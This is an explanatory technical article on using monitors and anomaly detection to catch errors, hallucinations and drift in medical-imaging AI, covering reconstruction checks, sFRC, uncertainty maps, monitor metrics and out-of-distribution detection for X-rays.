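# Anomaly detection as a safety layer for AI in medical imaging

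## Where imaging AI fails and what a monitor can watch

When anomaly detection is used as a safety layer in medical imaging, a second system (the monitor) runs beside an imaging AI (the monitored model) and signals when that AI may have failed. A flag is the monitor's signal that a person should look again at a scan, an output or a stretch of data. Hospitals have reason to want a monitor because an imaging AI can be badly wrong while the picture stays sharp and the software reports no fault.

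Most of the AI-enabled medical devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are in radiology. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. A peer-reviewed count of the same list up to December 2025 found nearly the same share, 1,094 of 1,430 records, according to *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), an announcement by the software company GigHz.

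Authorizations are a poor guide to how many hospitals use the software and a worse guide to whether it helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals and found three devices that anyone had evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Of the devices in Mesko's count, 1,553 came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Much of the evidence about how these products fail will therefore emerge after installation, and Congress and the FDA are still working out what oversight that requires.

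### One head CT, from scanner to signed report

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with slurred speech and has a head CT, AI can act on the scan at four points before a radiologist signs the report.

**Reconstruction** comes first. A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through the head from many angles, and software computes an image from the measurements. Neural networks now do part of that work, often by removing noise. *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such network on 100 patients with suspected stroke at Seoul National University Hospital, half of whom had a fresh stroke on a later MRI. The team reconstructed each scan twice, once by a conventional method and once with the network, and showed both versions in random order to two radiology residents and two neuroradiologists.

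All four readers preferred the AI images (4.02 against 3.23 on a five-point quality scale). The residents got better at telling stroke from no stroke, but the neuroradiologists' AUROC, roughly the chance that a reader rates a random stroke scan as more suspicious than a random stroke-free one, fell from 0.911 to 0.857. One 79-year-old woman with slurred speech had no fresh stroke on MRI that day or four days later. All four readers saw no acute lesion on her conventional image, but on the AI image three rated the probability of stroke as intermediate and one neuroradiologist rated it as high.

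Kim and colleagues hypothesize that the network made old damage in her brain stand out. The readers had no clinical information, so the effect may be smaller in practice. Still, the AI image had no visible faults and looked better than the conventional one. They advise experienced readers to view the two images side by side, which amounts to monitoring by hand.

Reconstruction can also invent structures as well as exaggerate them. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a paper by FDA scientists, shows an abdominal CT in which an AI model that sharpens low-resolution images added two loops of bowel. The paper defines a hallucination as an error plausible enough for the person or program using the output to accept it. A radiologist recognises a streak across a CT image as an error and knows its cause, but the extra bowel became evident only when the image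 was compared with a reference made from the full measurements.

**Routing** software determines which algorithms receive the finished scan and where it appears in the radiologist's queue. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, lists CT triage among the current uses of AI. If a scanner update changes the name of an image series, the routing software may no longer recognise it as a head CT. The bleed detector would then never receive the scan, and the worklist would show no alert, just as it does after a negative result.

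**Detection or measurement** is the next stage that can fail once the scan arrives. A detector may return "no hemorrhage" when a thin layer of blood lies against the inside of the skull, because blood and bone both appear bright. The scan then keeps its ordinary place in the queue. A measuring tool may include a harmless calcification in the volume of a bleed and give the radiologist a number that looks plausible.

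The last step is **report drafting**, in which a model writes text that the radiologist edits and signs. A bad draft might describe a bleed as "unchanged since the previous scan" for a patient with no previous scan. This step is mostly still to come for head CT in the United States. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI as of September 2026. The vendor Aidoc (2026) has announced an FDA breakthrough designation for software that drafts chest X-ray reports, but that designation is meant to speed a product's path to market and is not a clearance. Aidoc names errors, inconsistencies and automation bias (people's habit of going along with the machine) as known risks of such drafting. The FDA warned in an August 2026 discussion paper of confabulations that may look authentic to users, according to the law firm Mintz's summary in *FDA In Flux* (2026).

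An error in one model's output can also cause errors in the models that use it. A detector that receives an image with exaggerated old damage may wrongly mark a new stroke, and a drafting model may then describe that stroke in a fluent sentence. Granstedt and colleagues similarly point out that a harmless hallucination can become harmful once somebody uses the output for a later decision.

### Four things to watch

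A monitor can watch the reconstructed image, the incoming scan, the monitored model's output for one patient, or the stream of scans over time. This choice determines how soon the monitor can flag a problem and whether it needs a reference standard, which is the best available answer for judging an output, such as an expert panel's reading or a follow-up MRI.

| What the monitor watches | When it can raise a flag | Reference standard needed? |
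|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed image | Before reading | No, but it needs the scanner's raw measurements or a second reconstruction |
| Incoming scan | Before the monitored model runs | No |
| Output for one patient | During reading, or after the radiologist signs | No during reading; afterwards the signed report serves as one |
| Stream of scans | Usually weeks later | No for changes in scans or outputs; yes for a fall in accuracy |

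The natural check on a reconstructed image is whether it is physically consistent with the scanner's measurements. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) describes a method that works out which images are statistically compatible with the X-ray counts at the detector. It then flags any candidate images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that fall outside the compatible set, however good they look. But several different images can fit the same incomplete measurements, so an invented detail can pass if the data do not contradict it. Granstedt and colleagues treat it as a basic limit of imaging that no later processing can recover a detail the device never recorded.

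A monitor on the incoming scan looks for out-of-distribution scans, which are unlike those used to train the model. An example is a scan of a child's head sent to a model for adults. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls such inputs triggers of "hard failure", because a single one can produce a confident wrong answer. But how unusual a scan is serves only as a proxy for error. The model may read an unusual scan correctly and then miss a bleed on an ordinary one, and this kind of monitor cannot detect that miss.

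Monitoring the output comes closer to telling the radiologist whether to believe this answer for this patient. Stanford researchers built a monitor for brain bleeds that compares the product's answer with those of five other models. Another approach compares the product's answer with the radiologist's signed report. This checks the product against a human opinion, but any disagreement is flagged only after the radiologist has read the scan.

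The stream is a different sort of object, because no single scan in it need look wrong. Guan and colleagues set the problem up as a comparison of two windows of data. Let P_ref be the distribution of scans in a reference period and P_cur the distribution in a recent one. The monitor computes a distance δ between them and raises a flag when

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε,

where ε is a threshold that somebody has to choose. The same test works on the model's outputs, for instance on the share of scans it calls positive. If reference answers exist, the monitor can skip the proxy and check whether accuracy has dropped by more than a set margin below its value at validation. A stream monitor could also catch the routing failure above, if it simply counts how many head CTs reach the detector each day.

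Drift is a change over time in the scans, the patients, or the relation between images and diagnoses. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Here, X is the image and Y is the true diagnosis.

- **Drift in the inputs** (covariate shift): P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the chance of a diagnosis given the image, stays put. Their example is a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones. A new scanner can also change the images.
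- **Drift in prevalence** (label shift): P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays put. Prevalence is the share of scans in which the condition is present. If a hospital becomes a trauma center, more of its head CTs will contain blood, though each bleed looks as it did before.
- **Drift in the relation between image and diagnosis** (concept shift): P(Y | X) changes. New guidelines can do this, when doctors start giving the same image a different label.

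The third case is the hardest to detect for a monitor without reference answers. If the distribution of images, P(X), and the model are both unchanged, the distribution of outputs can't change either, because the outputs depend only on the images. Both comparisons therefore show no change even as the model becomes less accurate. In practice the images often shift a little too, as Guan and colleagues note, but a hospital can't rely on that.

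When prevalence drifts, a model can misjudge risk even if it still ranks patients in the right order. One built where 10% of patients have a condition, for example, may underestimate risk where 20% do. Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking held steady but the predicted probabilities became less accurate, so a monitor that tracked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

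### Closed products and late answers

Many ways of estimating a model's confidence need its training data, weights or intermediate calculations. A hospital that buys a bleed detector typically gets none of these. It sends in a scan and receives an answer, which makes the product a black-box model. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), concludes that this lack of access rules out nearly all real-time monitoring methods for commercial products. Hospitals often can't rely on published evidence instead, because 64% of the 100 commercial radiology products in a survey cited by Guan and colleagues had no peer-reviewed evidence.

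With generative AI, the vendor may not fully understand its product either. Mintz reports that the FDA's August paper lists limited visibility into third-party foundation models (large general models on which other companies build products) among the risks. A product can change because a supplier changed the underlying model. In one study that Guan and colleagues review, researchers asked GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions some months apart and got a different answer 25.5% of the time.

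Reference standards are also scarce. Kim and colleagues had an MRI within a day for every patient because they selected patients who had one, but reference standards are less consistently available in ordinary practice. The radiologist's report arrives after a warning would have been most useful, and it can share the AI's mistake, particularly if the radiologist saw the AI's answer first. A patient whose scan looks clear may never have another, so nobody finds out whether the "no hemorrhage" was right. References are even harder to obtain for reconstructed images, because the ideal reference would be a second image from fuller measurements, and taking those for everyone would defeat the purpose of a faster or lower-dose scan. According to Stanford HAI, most monitoring today is a retrospective review of a small number of hand-labelled scans.

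### How to score a monitor

Radiology research also uses "anomaly detection" to mean finding disease by picking out scans that look unlike healthy ones. Finding errors in an AI's output is a different task, though the same statistics serve both. If the AI correctly detects a large hemorrhage, the scan is a positive for disease detection but a negative for error detection, because there is no error to catch. If the AI reports a bleed in a healthy brain, the scan is a negative for disease detection but a positive for error detection. A reported sensitivity of 90% for bleeds therefore doesn't measure how many of the AI's mistakes a monitor would catch.

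For a monitor, the measures are these:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of the monitored model's errors that the monitor flags. The rest are missed errors.
- **Specificity** is the share of correct outputs that it leaves alone. A flag on a correct output is a false alarm.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that are correct.
- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to monitors that give each output a suspicion score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

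A drift monitor flags periods of time rather than individual patients, so its results need to be counted by period. A false alarm is then a flagged period in which performance had not fallen.

Suppose a detector processes 1,000 head CTs and gets 20 wrong. A monitor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity checks every output.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
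| AI right | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The 16 is 80% of 20, and the 49 is 5% of 980. So the positive predictive value is 16/65, or about 25%, and a radiologist who follows up every flag will find the AI was right roughly three times in four. This happens with a monitor whose headline figures sound good, and the reason is just that correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1. In general, if e is the monitored model's error rate,

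positive predictive value = (sensitivity × e) / (sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e)).

The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong. If the detector gets 100 scans in 1,000 wrong, nearly two flags in three are correct. If it improves to 5 errors in 1,000 and the monitor stays the same, the monitor raises 4 correct flags and about 50 false alarms. Only about one flag in thirteen is then correct, which makes the monitor more annoying to use even though the detector is better. AUROC doesn't reflect this change because it compares wrong outputs with right ones regardless of how many there are of each.

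Raising specificity helps most. If specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity stays at 80%, the original example produces about 10 false alarms instead of 49, and about 62% of flags are correct. But sensitivity usually falls, because a stricter threshold on the same score tends to miss more errors.

Whether 65 flags are too many depends on how much effort the rechecks take and what kinds of errors the AI made. Overall, 2% of the AI's answers are wrong, compared with 0.4% of the 935 that the monitor doesn't flag. But the table doesn't separate false alarms from missed hemorrhages. If the 16 errors the monitor caught were all healthy brains that the AI had called bleeding, and the 4 it didn't catch were all real hemorrhages, its sensitivity would still be 80%, but it would have caught none of the hemorrhages that the AI missed.

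## Reconstructed images that add or erase anatomy

Reconstruction often starts from incomplete data. An MRI scanner collects a grid of numbers called k-space, line by line, and each number gives the strength of one pattern of stripes in the picture. Broad stripes carry overall shape and brightness, and fine stripes carry edges and small details. A standard formula, the inverse Fourier transform, turns a full grid into an image. Faster protocols skip some lines to shorten the time the patient has to lie still. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner collects about a quarter of them. CT is already quick, but it exposes the patient to radiation. A low-dose CT uses fewer X-rays, which makes the measurements noisier, or takes views from fewer angles, which leaves gaps between them.

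A network learns to fill in what the scan left out by training on images computed from reduced data until its output resembles the images from full data. Its output then reflects both the patient's measurements and whatever anatomy was common in the training scans.

Reconstruction networks work well enough that hospitals have reason to scan faster. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Radmanesh and colleagues of brain images from one such network. All of the fourfold-accelerated images were fit for general diagnostic use, as were 97% at sixfold, 62% at eightfold and 17% at tenfold. Some patients could therefore have a much shorter scan, but hospitals typically stop at fourfold because they have no automatic way to tell which of the faster images are reliable.

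Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, cite a study of clinical scans made with Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had newly introduced artifacts. In two patients, new artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examination showed no lesion there. Iagaru and colleagues take the study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. However, 84.8% is not a hallucination rate, because "artifact" covers any flaw in an image.

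### A scanner with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The images (5, 5), (9, 1) and (10, 0) all fit this measurement. Each image is the sum of a part that the measurement determines and a part that it doesn't.

| Image | Sum | Measured part | Unmeasured part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 10 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |
| (9, 1) | 10 | (5, 5) | (4, −4) |
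| (10, 0) | 10 | (5, 5) | (5, −5) |
| (9, 3) | 12 | (6, 6) | (3, −3) |

The unmeasured part always has the form (d, −d). Its two pixels add to zero, so adding it to an image does not change the sum. Mathematicians call the set of all such images the **null space** of the scanner.

Suppose the patient's true image is (5, 5), an even piece of tissue. A network trained mostly on patients with a bright left pixel may return (9, 1), which adds a bright spot. If the true image is (10, 0) and the network returns (5, 5), it erases one. A monitor that checks the output against the raw data would flag neither error, because both outputs sum to 10, the value the scanner measured. It would flag (9, 3), which sums to 12.

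In a real scan with a single receiver coil and fourfold acceleration, about three quarters of the numbers that define the image lie in the null space, the part that the scan doesn't measure. Multiple coils recover some of them. Many reconstruction networks already check the image against the raw data. The one that Giannakopoulos and colleagues use has 12 stages and restores agreement with the measured data in each. A separate monitor that repeats the check will therefore find little, since most of the remaining errors are in the null space. The CT method that compares an image with the X-ray counts at the detector has the same limit.

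Iagaru and colleagues prove a version of this that allows for noise. If a reconstruction agrees with the data to within the noise level, any false detail in it can change the scanner's reading by at most twice that level.

They also show that some error is unavoidable. In the two-pixel case, whichever of the three candidates a program returns will be wrong for the other two patients. The most different pair, (5, 5) and (10, 0), are √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 apart, so no program can bring its worst error below half that distance, about 3.5. The compromise (7.5, 2.5) has this error for both patients. A second measurement, say of the left pixel alone, would show which candidate is correct, which a better network can't do.

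Iagaru and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that estimates how ambiguous a scan is. It takes a library of realistic images, simulates the scanner's reading for each, keeps those that match the patient's measurements to within the noise, and reports the largest distance between any two of them. They applied the theory to accelerated MRI, satellite pictures and handwritten digits. The estimate can only be too low, because a finite library may lack the image that differs most. A large value is a reason to scan longer, but a small one is weak reassurance, especially if the library contains few patients with the disease in question.

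### What counts as a hallucination

Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, define a hallucination by its cause. Every method that fills in missing data relies on a prior, meaning its assumptions about what images look like, whether somebody wrote them down as a rule or a network learned them. A hallucination is a false structure that comes from the prior and that nobody could reliably recover from the measurements. The paper gives two maps to locate such structures:

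- **Measured part:** the measured part of the output, minus the image computed from the data alone.
- **Unmeasured part:** the unmeasured part of the output, minus the unmeasured part of the true object, counted only at pixels where the output's unmeasured part isn't zero.

A hospital could compute the first map for any patient if it had the raw data and a mathematical model of the scanner. The second map requires the true object, which the scan was meant to reveal. If the true object is (5, 5) and the network returns (9, 1), the second map is (4, −4).

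When the truth is (10, 0) and the output is (5, 5), the output has no unmeasured part, so the condition about zeros makes the map zero everywhere. The bright spot is gone, but by this definition the method hallucinated nothing because it filled nothing in. Bhadra and colleagues chose this condition so that an image computed from the data alone would never count as hallucinated. They note that such an image can still have artifacts.

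The FDA scientists, Granstedt and colleagues, call an error a hallucination if the user would accept it as plausible. They rate the error's impact separately, so a hallucination may be impactful or benign for the task at hand. The threshold of plausibility depends on the user, so the same false structure could be a hallucination for a patient and an ordinary error for a radiologist. They leave measuring that threshold to later studies.

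The two definitions can give different results for the same image. In simulated MRI scans, Bhadra and colleagues found a distinct false structure that appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the hallucination map. They don't count it as a hallucination, but under the FDA scientists' definition it would be one if a radiologist took it for anatomy. The opposite can happen if a scanner covers half of a body part and a network predicts the rest. The prediction comes from the prior, but Granstedt and colleagues expect that it could be distorted enough for experts to recognise the error.

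The 2021 definition gives someone building a monitor a quantity to compute, provided the true object is available. The FDA scientists' definition is closer to what harms patients and also covers invented sentences in AI-drafted reports, but applying it requires judging what a particular reader would believe.

Bhadra and colleagues used their maps to test how well a network reconstructs images of patients unlike those it was trained on. They trained a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, on 2,500 adult brain images at threefold acceleration. They then tested it and two methods that use no training images on 69 adult images and 69 images of children from a study of epilepsy surgery. On the adult images, the U-Net recovered fine structures that the other two methods smoothed away. On the children's images it lost that advantage, and in the regions marked by its hallucination maps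 it did worse on average than one of the other methods. Kelkar, in Imaging Technology News (2022), writes that such errors can range from a slight flaw at a tissue boundary to "an entire fold of tissue in the brain."

### sFRC: comparing small patches with a reference

Bhadra's maps need a full mathematical model of the scanner, which developers of image-enhancing software often don't have. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only two finished images, the AI image and a reference image of the same patient made from full data. All four authors work at the FDA's device center, as do Granstedt and colleagues, and two of the four also co-wrote the Granstedt paper.

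The name stands for scanning Fourier ring correlation. It rests on two observations. Hallucinations that people overlook are usually small, so a similarity score for the whole image hardly changes when one appears. And they tend to show up in the middle range of detail, between the broad shapes and the finest edges. The test has five steps:

1. Cut both images into small matching patches, for example 64 × 64 pixels.
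2. Take the Fourier transform of each patch, which breaks it down into stripe patterns, and group the patterns into rings. All patterns in a ring are about equally fine.
3. For each ring q, compute how well the AI patch F₁ agrees with the reference patch F₂:

   FRC(q) = Σ F₁·F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²),

   where the sums run over the points in the ring and * marks the complex conjugate. A value of 1 means full agreement.
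4. Follow the curve from coarse rings to fine ones and note the frequency x_c at which it falls to a fixed level. Kc and colleagues used 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI.
5. Flag the patch if x_c is at or below a threshold x_h.

A low x_c means that the two patches stop matching while the detail is still fairly coarse. The threshold should lie between the coarsest rings, which nearly always match whether or not there is a hallucination, and the finest rings, which nearly always differ because noise dominates them even in two full scans of the same object.

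To set the threshold x_h, experts mark known hallucinations on a few tuning images. The threshold is the highest x_c among the marked patches plus a tiny margin. If three marked patches had crossings at 0.28, 0.31 and 0.34 per millimetre, x_h would be just above 0.34. This catches every marked example by construction, but faithful patches can also fall below the threshold, and the rule doesn't limit how many. In the first CT test the rule gave 0.35, and the team lowered the threshold to 0.33 because that still caught all three kinds of hallucination they had marked. In patches of 96 × 96 pixels or more, well-reconstructed surroundings mask a small error, while patches of 32 × 32 or less increase false alarms.

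Kc and colleagues first tested CT super-resolution. They reduced the resolution of CT images fourfold and used a network called SRGAN to restore it. SRGAN had been trained on six patients' scans processed with a smooth filter. They tested it on 188 images of a seventh patient, first processed with the smooth filter and then with a sharp one absent from its training data. They also tested a more advanced network, SR-WGAN, and bicubic interpolation, a standard formula for enlarging images that needs no training.

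| Method | Patches flagged, smooth images | Patches flagged, sharp images |
|---|---|---|
| SRGAN | 3.7% (451 of 12,032) | 6.5% (787 of 12,032) |
| SR-WGAN | 4.2% (502) | 7.5% (901) |
| Bicubic interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% |

SRGAN had 75% more flagged patches on the unfamiliar images, although the patient was the same. Kc and colleagues interpret this as the expected decline on unfamiliar data. But the rate for bicubic interpolation (bottom row), which has no training data, also rose, by 2.2 percentage points. Part of SRGAN's 2.8-point rise may therefore come from sharp images having more detail to lose.

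sFRC flags a patch when its detail doesn't match the reference, whether the software added something, removed it or blurred it. This is why it flagged more than a third of the patches from interpolation (bottom row), which blurs an image but doesn't add structures such as a loop of bowel. Some of these mismatches matter a great deal. In one place SRGAN gave fat the brightness of air, and radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air where none belongs.

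SR-WGAN scored better than SRGAN on standard whole-image measures of similarity, but sFRC flagged more patches in its images. Kc and colleagues can't tell whether SR-WGAN hallucinated more or the extra flags were false alarms. They found that sFRC works better on a stack of neighbouring slices than on a single slice, because when it missed an error on one slice and the error continued onto the next, it often flagged it there.

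For the second problem, threefold-accelerated MRI, they reused the U-Net from Bhadra's group, which was trained on adults, and four images of children's brains. All the test data were therefore unfamiliar, so there is no rate on familiar data for comparison. They used a fifth image for tuning, with Bhadra's hallucination maps in place of expert marks. sFRC flagged 21.9% of the U-Net's 196 patches and 21.4% of those from a conventional method with no training. For the plain inverse Fourier transform, it flagged 1.0% with nearly full data, 11.2% at twofold acceleration and 30.6% at threefold. The U-Net at threefold acceleration therefore had a lower rate than the plain transform at threefold, but a higher rate than the transform at twofold.

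The third problem was a CT reconstructed from only 36 views by PAIL, a recent method that combines a network with scanner physics. sFRC flagged nothing with a threshold of 0.33 and 64-pixel patches, but it flagged several regions with a threshold of 0.50 and 48-pixel patches. The team and a medical officer confirmed errors including altered bowel, false dark bands and missing boundaries between muscles. Since the same errors were present when sFRC flagged nothing, a lack of flags means little unless one knows how strict the setting was. Kc and colleagues give no hallucination rate for this problem.

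None of these percentages is a share of confirmed hallucinations. A medical officer who helped review the flagged MRI patches found some anomaly in the great majority, which suggests few were outright false alarms, though some of the anomalies might not matter clinically. The team found errors that sFRC missed, including one that Bhadra's maps also missed, but nobody counted how many it missed in total. The CT images used for tuning came from the same patient as the test images, so the results probably overstate the method's performance.

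Still, sFRC is useful before a hospital starts using a product. A developer or hospital physicist can take full scans, discard part of the data, reconstruct images from the rest with the AI and see what sFRC flags. This shows which anatomy the AI reconstructs poorly and at what acceleration, and whether a new software version is better. The test needs no extra scanning if somebody has kept the raw data, so a hospital could repeat it after each update.

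It can't monitor live scans, as Kc and colleagues acknowledge, because a patient who has a fast scan has no full scan to serve as a reference.

### Error maps without a reference

Giannakopoulos and colleagues estimate the error from the reconstructed image alone. They leave the reconstruction network unchanged and train two U-Nets to predict a lower and an upper bound for the true brightness of each pixel. The distance between the bounds is the uncertainty at that pixel.

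The U-Nets learn the bounds by quantile regression, which penalises the two kinds of mistake unequally. Let y be the true brightness and q the predicted bound. For a bound at level a, the penalty is

a × (y − q) if the truth lies above the bound, and (1 − a) × (q − y) otherwise.

If a is 0.95, the penalty is 9.5 for a bound that is 10 units too low and 0.5 for one that is 10 units too high. The average penalty is lowest when about 95% of true values fall below the bound.

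A calibration step then corrects intervals that are too narrow or too wide. Using scans held back from training, the team finds the smallest factor λ that makes the intervals cover the required share of true pixel values, then scales the distance between each reconstructed pixel value and its two bounds by λ. For example, if a pixel has a reconstructed brightness of 100 and the U-Nets put the bounds at 96 and 106, λ = 1.5 moves them to 94 and 109. The uncertainty is the width of the new interval, 15. For brain scans, λ rose from 1.31 at twofold acceleration to 1.87 at tenfold, so the raw intervals were too narrow throughout, especially for faster scans.

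The guarantee holds on average over many pixels, in scans like those used for calibration, and doesn't cover any particular lesion. The paper sets the permitted share of pixels outside the intervals at 90%. Taken literally, this means only 10% need to fall inside, but it may be a mistake for the more usual 10% outside.

The team tested the maps on 558 brain scans and 99 knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection that includes the full data needed to compute the true error. The simpler alternative, a residual-based map, came from a network that learns to predict the size of the error directly. The table gives the average correlation between each map and the true error, where 1 would be perfect.

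| Acceleration | 2× | 4× | 6× | 8× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, quantile regression | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Brain, residual-based | | 0.69 | | | |
| Knee, quantile regression | | 0.80 | 0.82 | | |
| Knee, residual-based | | 0.24 | | | |

The main result, a correlation of about 90% or more at fourfold acceleration and above, compared with under 70% for the residual-based map, is for the brain. Both methods have lower correlations on the knee. The residual map's failure on knees seems more likely to come from the smaller training set (973 scans, against 4,469 for the brain) than from the small calibration set of 50 scans, which is the explanation Giannakopoulos and colleagues give. The calibration set can't be the reason, because calibration multiplies the whole map by one number and so leaves the correlation unchanged.

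The team blurred both maps before comparing them, so the figures describe how well the uncertainty map tracks patches of error rather than single pixels. The correlation averaged 0.96 within small regions of the brain images at fourfold acceleration, so it isn't due only to the contrast between the head and the empty background, where errors and uncertainty are both low.

The paper doesn't report how many hallucinated structures the map would catch. The two-pixel scanner shows why it could catch far fewer than the correlation suggests. If the true image was close to (9, 1) for nearly every training patient for whom the network returned (9, 1), the map will give that output a narrow interval. When the network returns (9, 1) for a new patient whose true image is (5, 5), the false bright spot then gets low uncertainty, and the monitor misses it.

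Prior-versus-data information maps more directly identify where a reconstruction might add or erase anatomy. *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, a paper from a workshop on machine learning for astrophysics, computes how tightly each pixel is constrained by the measurements and by the prior learned from training images. Both quantities are diagonal entries of a Fisher information matrix, the standard measure of how much data reveal about an unknown. The method flags a pixel as prone to hallucination if the prior outweighs the data. A flagged pixel may still be correct, but the training images did more than the patient's scan to determine it.

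The method is fast enough for very large images, but it is aimed at sky surveys and the paper includes no medical test. The two-pixel scanner also shows a problem with assessing each pixel separately. If the noise has variance σ², the measured sum gives each pixel an information value of 1/σ², which is high when noise is low. That value describes how precisely the data would determine the left pixel if the right one were already known. Because neither is known, both pixels can look well measured even though the scan contains no information about the difference between them. How much this matters for a real MRI scan would depend on which lines the scanner skipped.

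A third option is to train a detector on artificial hallucinations, which *HalluGen* (2025) generates in brain MRI. Its detector takes the measurement and the reconstruction and classifies the pair. After training, it needs no reference image. But because it was trained on generated examples, it would have little basis for detecting an unfamiliar kind of hallucination that agrees with the measurement.

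### When a whole ensemble makes the same mistake

Another common approach is to reconstruct the same scan several times, with several networks or repeated runs of one, and map how much the brightness varies at each voxel (a pixel in a 3D scan). High variation indicates uncertainty. But if all the reconstructions contain the same error, the variation there is zero. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such maps may present hallucinations as high-confidence features.

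In *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?*, Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues (2025) examined whether voxelwise uncertainty tracks changes in anatomy. They trained groups of five to ten networks for each of five designs and ran them on brain scans of presumably healthy people. They measured shape as well as brightness. One shape measure came from the warp needed to align a reconstruction with the full-data image. This warp shows where tissue has swollen or shrunk. For another, a segmentation program outlined 32 brain structures and computed their volumes.

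KIKINet, the worst design, distorted local volumes by up to about 6% over large areas. The best, a recurrent variational network, stayed within about 3%, and its distortions were more localized. The voxelwise variation maps did not show the consistent part of these distortions. The two designs with the best standard image-quality scores had less variation in the volumes but more bias. Their networks produced similar volumes that were wrong in the same direction, so a hospital that relied on agreement between networks would have trusted these two designs most. Errors of this size can matter because drug trials for Alzheimer's and Huntington's disease often use the volumes of brain structures to judge whether a treatment works.

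Trautmann and colleagues based their finding about the maps on comparing them by eye and give no correlation for it. The finding also applies to variation within groups of networks. A quantile-regression map might do better because it learns from the true images, so it can pick up a bias that recurs in training. But Giannakopoulos and colleagues compared brightness, so it is still unknown whether their map would reveal a shrunken hippocampus.

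### When real disease raises the flag

The quantile-regression maps often show high uncertainty over real lesions. In one patient who had previously had skull surgery, uncertainty rose at fourfold acceleration and above, both at the lesion and in the area the surgery had distorted. This makes sense if the training scans contained few such lesions, since the network would then make larger errors there. Giannakopoulos and colleagues suggest using a tenfold-accelerated scan to quickly identify patients who need a longer one.

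High uncertainty over a correctly reconstructed tumour is useful for detecting disease, but it is a false alarm when the goal is to catch reconstruction errors. The radiologist sees the same bright patch whether the tumour is real or was added by the reconstruction, and could dismiss a true finding by reading "uncertain" as "probably not real".

An erased tumour is even harder to detect. The U-Nets receive only the finished image, which looks like healthy tissue if the lesion has vanished without a trace. The map may well stay dark where the tumour was, giving the radiologist no warning. The paper's examples show lesions that survived reconstruction, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

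A flag should therefore prompt the scanner to measure the area again. Giannakopoulos and colleagues propose that the scanner could collect more k-space lines when uncertainty is high, while the patient is still inside. They tried setting the threshold at the highest uncertainty found at fourfold acceleration, an acceleration that radiologists generally accept. The uncertainty for one healthy brain stayed below this threshold even at tenfold. Of three abnormal brains, one stayed below it at sixfold and the other two exceeded it. Every flag would add a few minutes to the scan, and four brains are too few to estimate how often patients would be flagged when their first image was right.

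## Scans unlike the training data: checking the input before the model reads it

After reconstruction, a scan goes to a model that will usually accept any image in the right format. A network trained on adults' chest X-rays will return an answer for a child's chest X-ray, and may return one for an ultrasound, with no sign in the answer that the image was unlike its training data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for such out-of-distribution scans, built at the FDA's device center and tested on public images. The monitor flags both single scans and changes in a daily stream of scans.

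### From a scan to a distance

Comparing two X-rays pixel by pixel tells little, because patients differ in size and position. The monitor works in three steps instead:

1. A neural network turns each scan into a list of numbers, its feature vector. For X-rays, the team took these numbers from a late layer of a network that they had trained to separate healthy chests from abnormal ones. Simpler features, such as average brightness and texture, couldn't separate chest X-rays from other images.
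2. The monitor measures how far this vector lies from the average vector of the training scans.
3. It flags the scan if the distance is more than three standard deviations from the mean distance among the training scans.

One way to measure the distance is the **Mahalanobis distance**,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the scan's feature vector, μ is the average vector and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

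Suppose each scan has only two features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in ordinary scans they nearly always rise together (correlation 0.9). Scan A has features (2, 2) and scan B has (2, −2). Both are a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the center. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for A and 8.9 for B, because B combines two values that hardly ever occur together.

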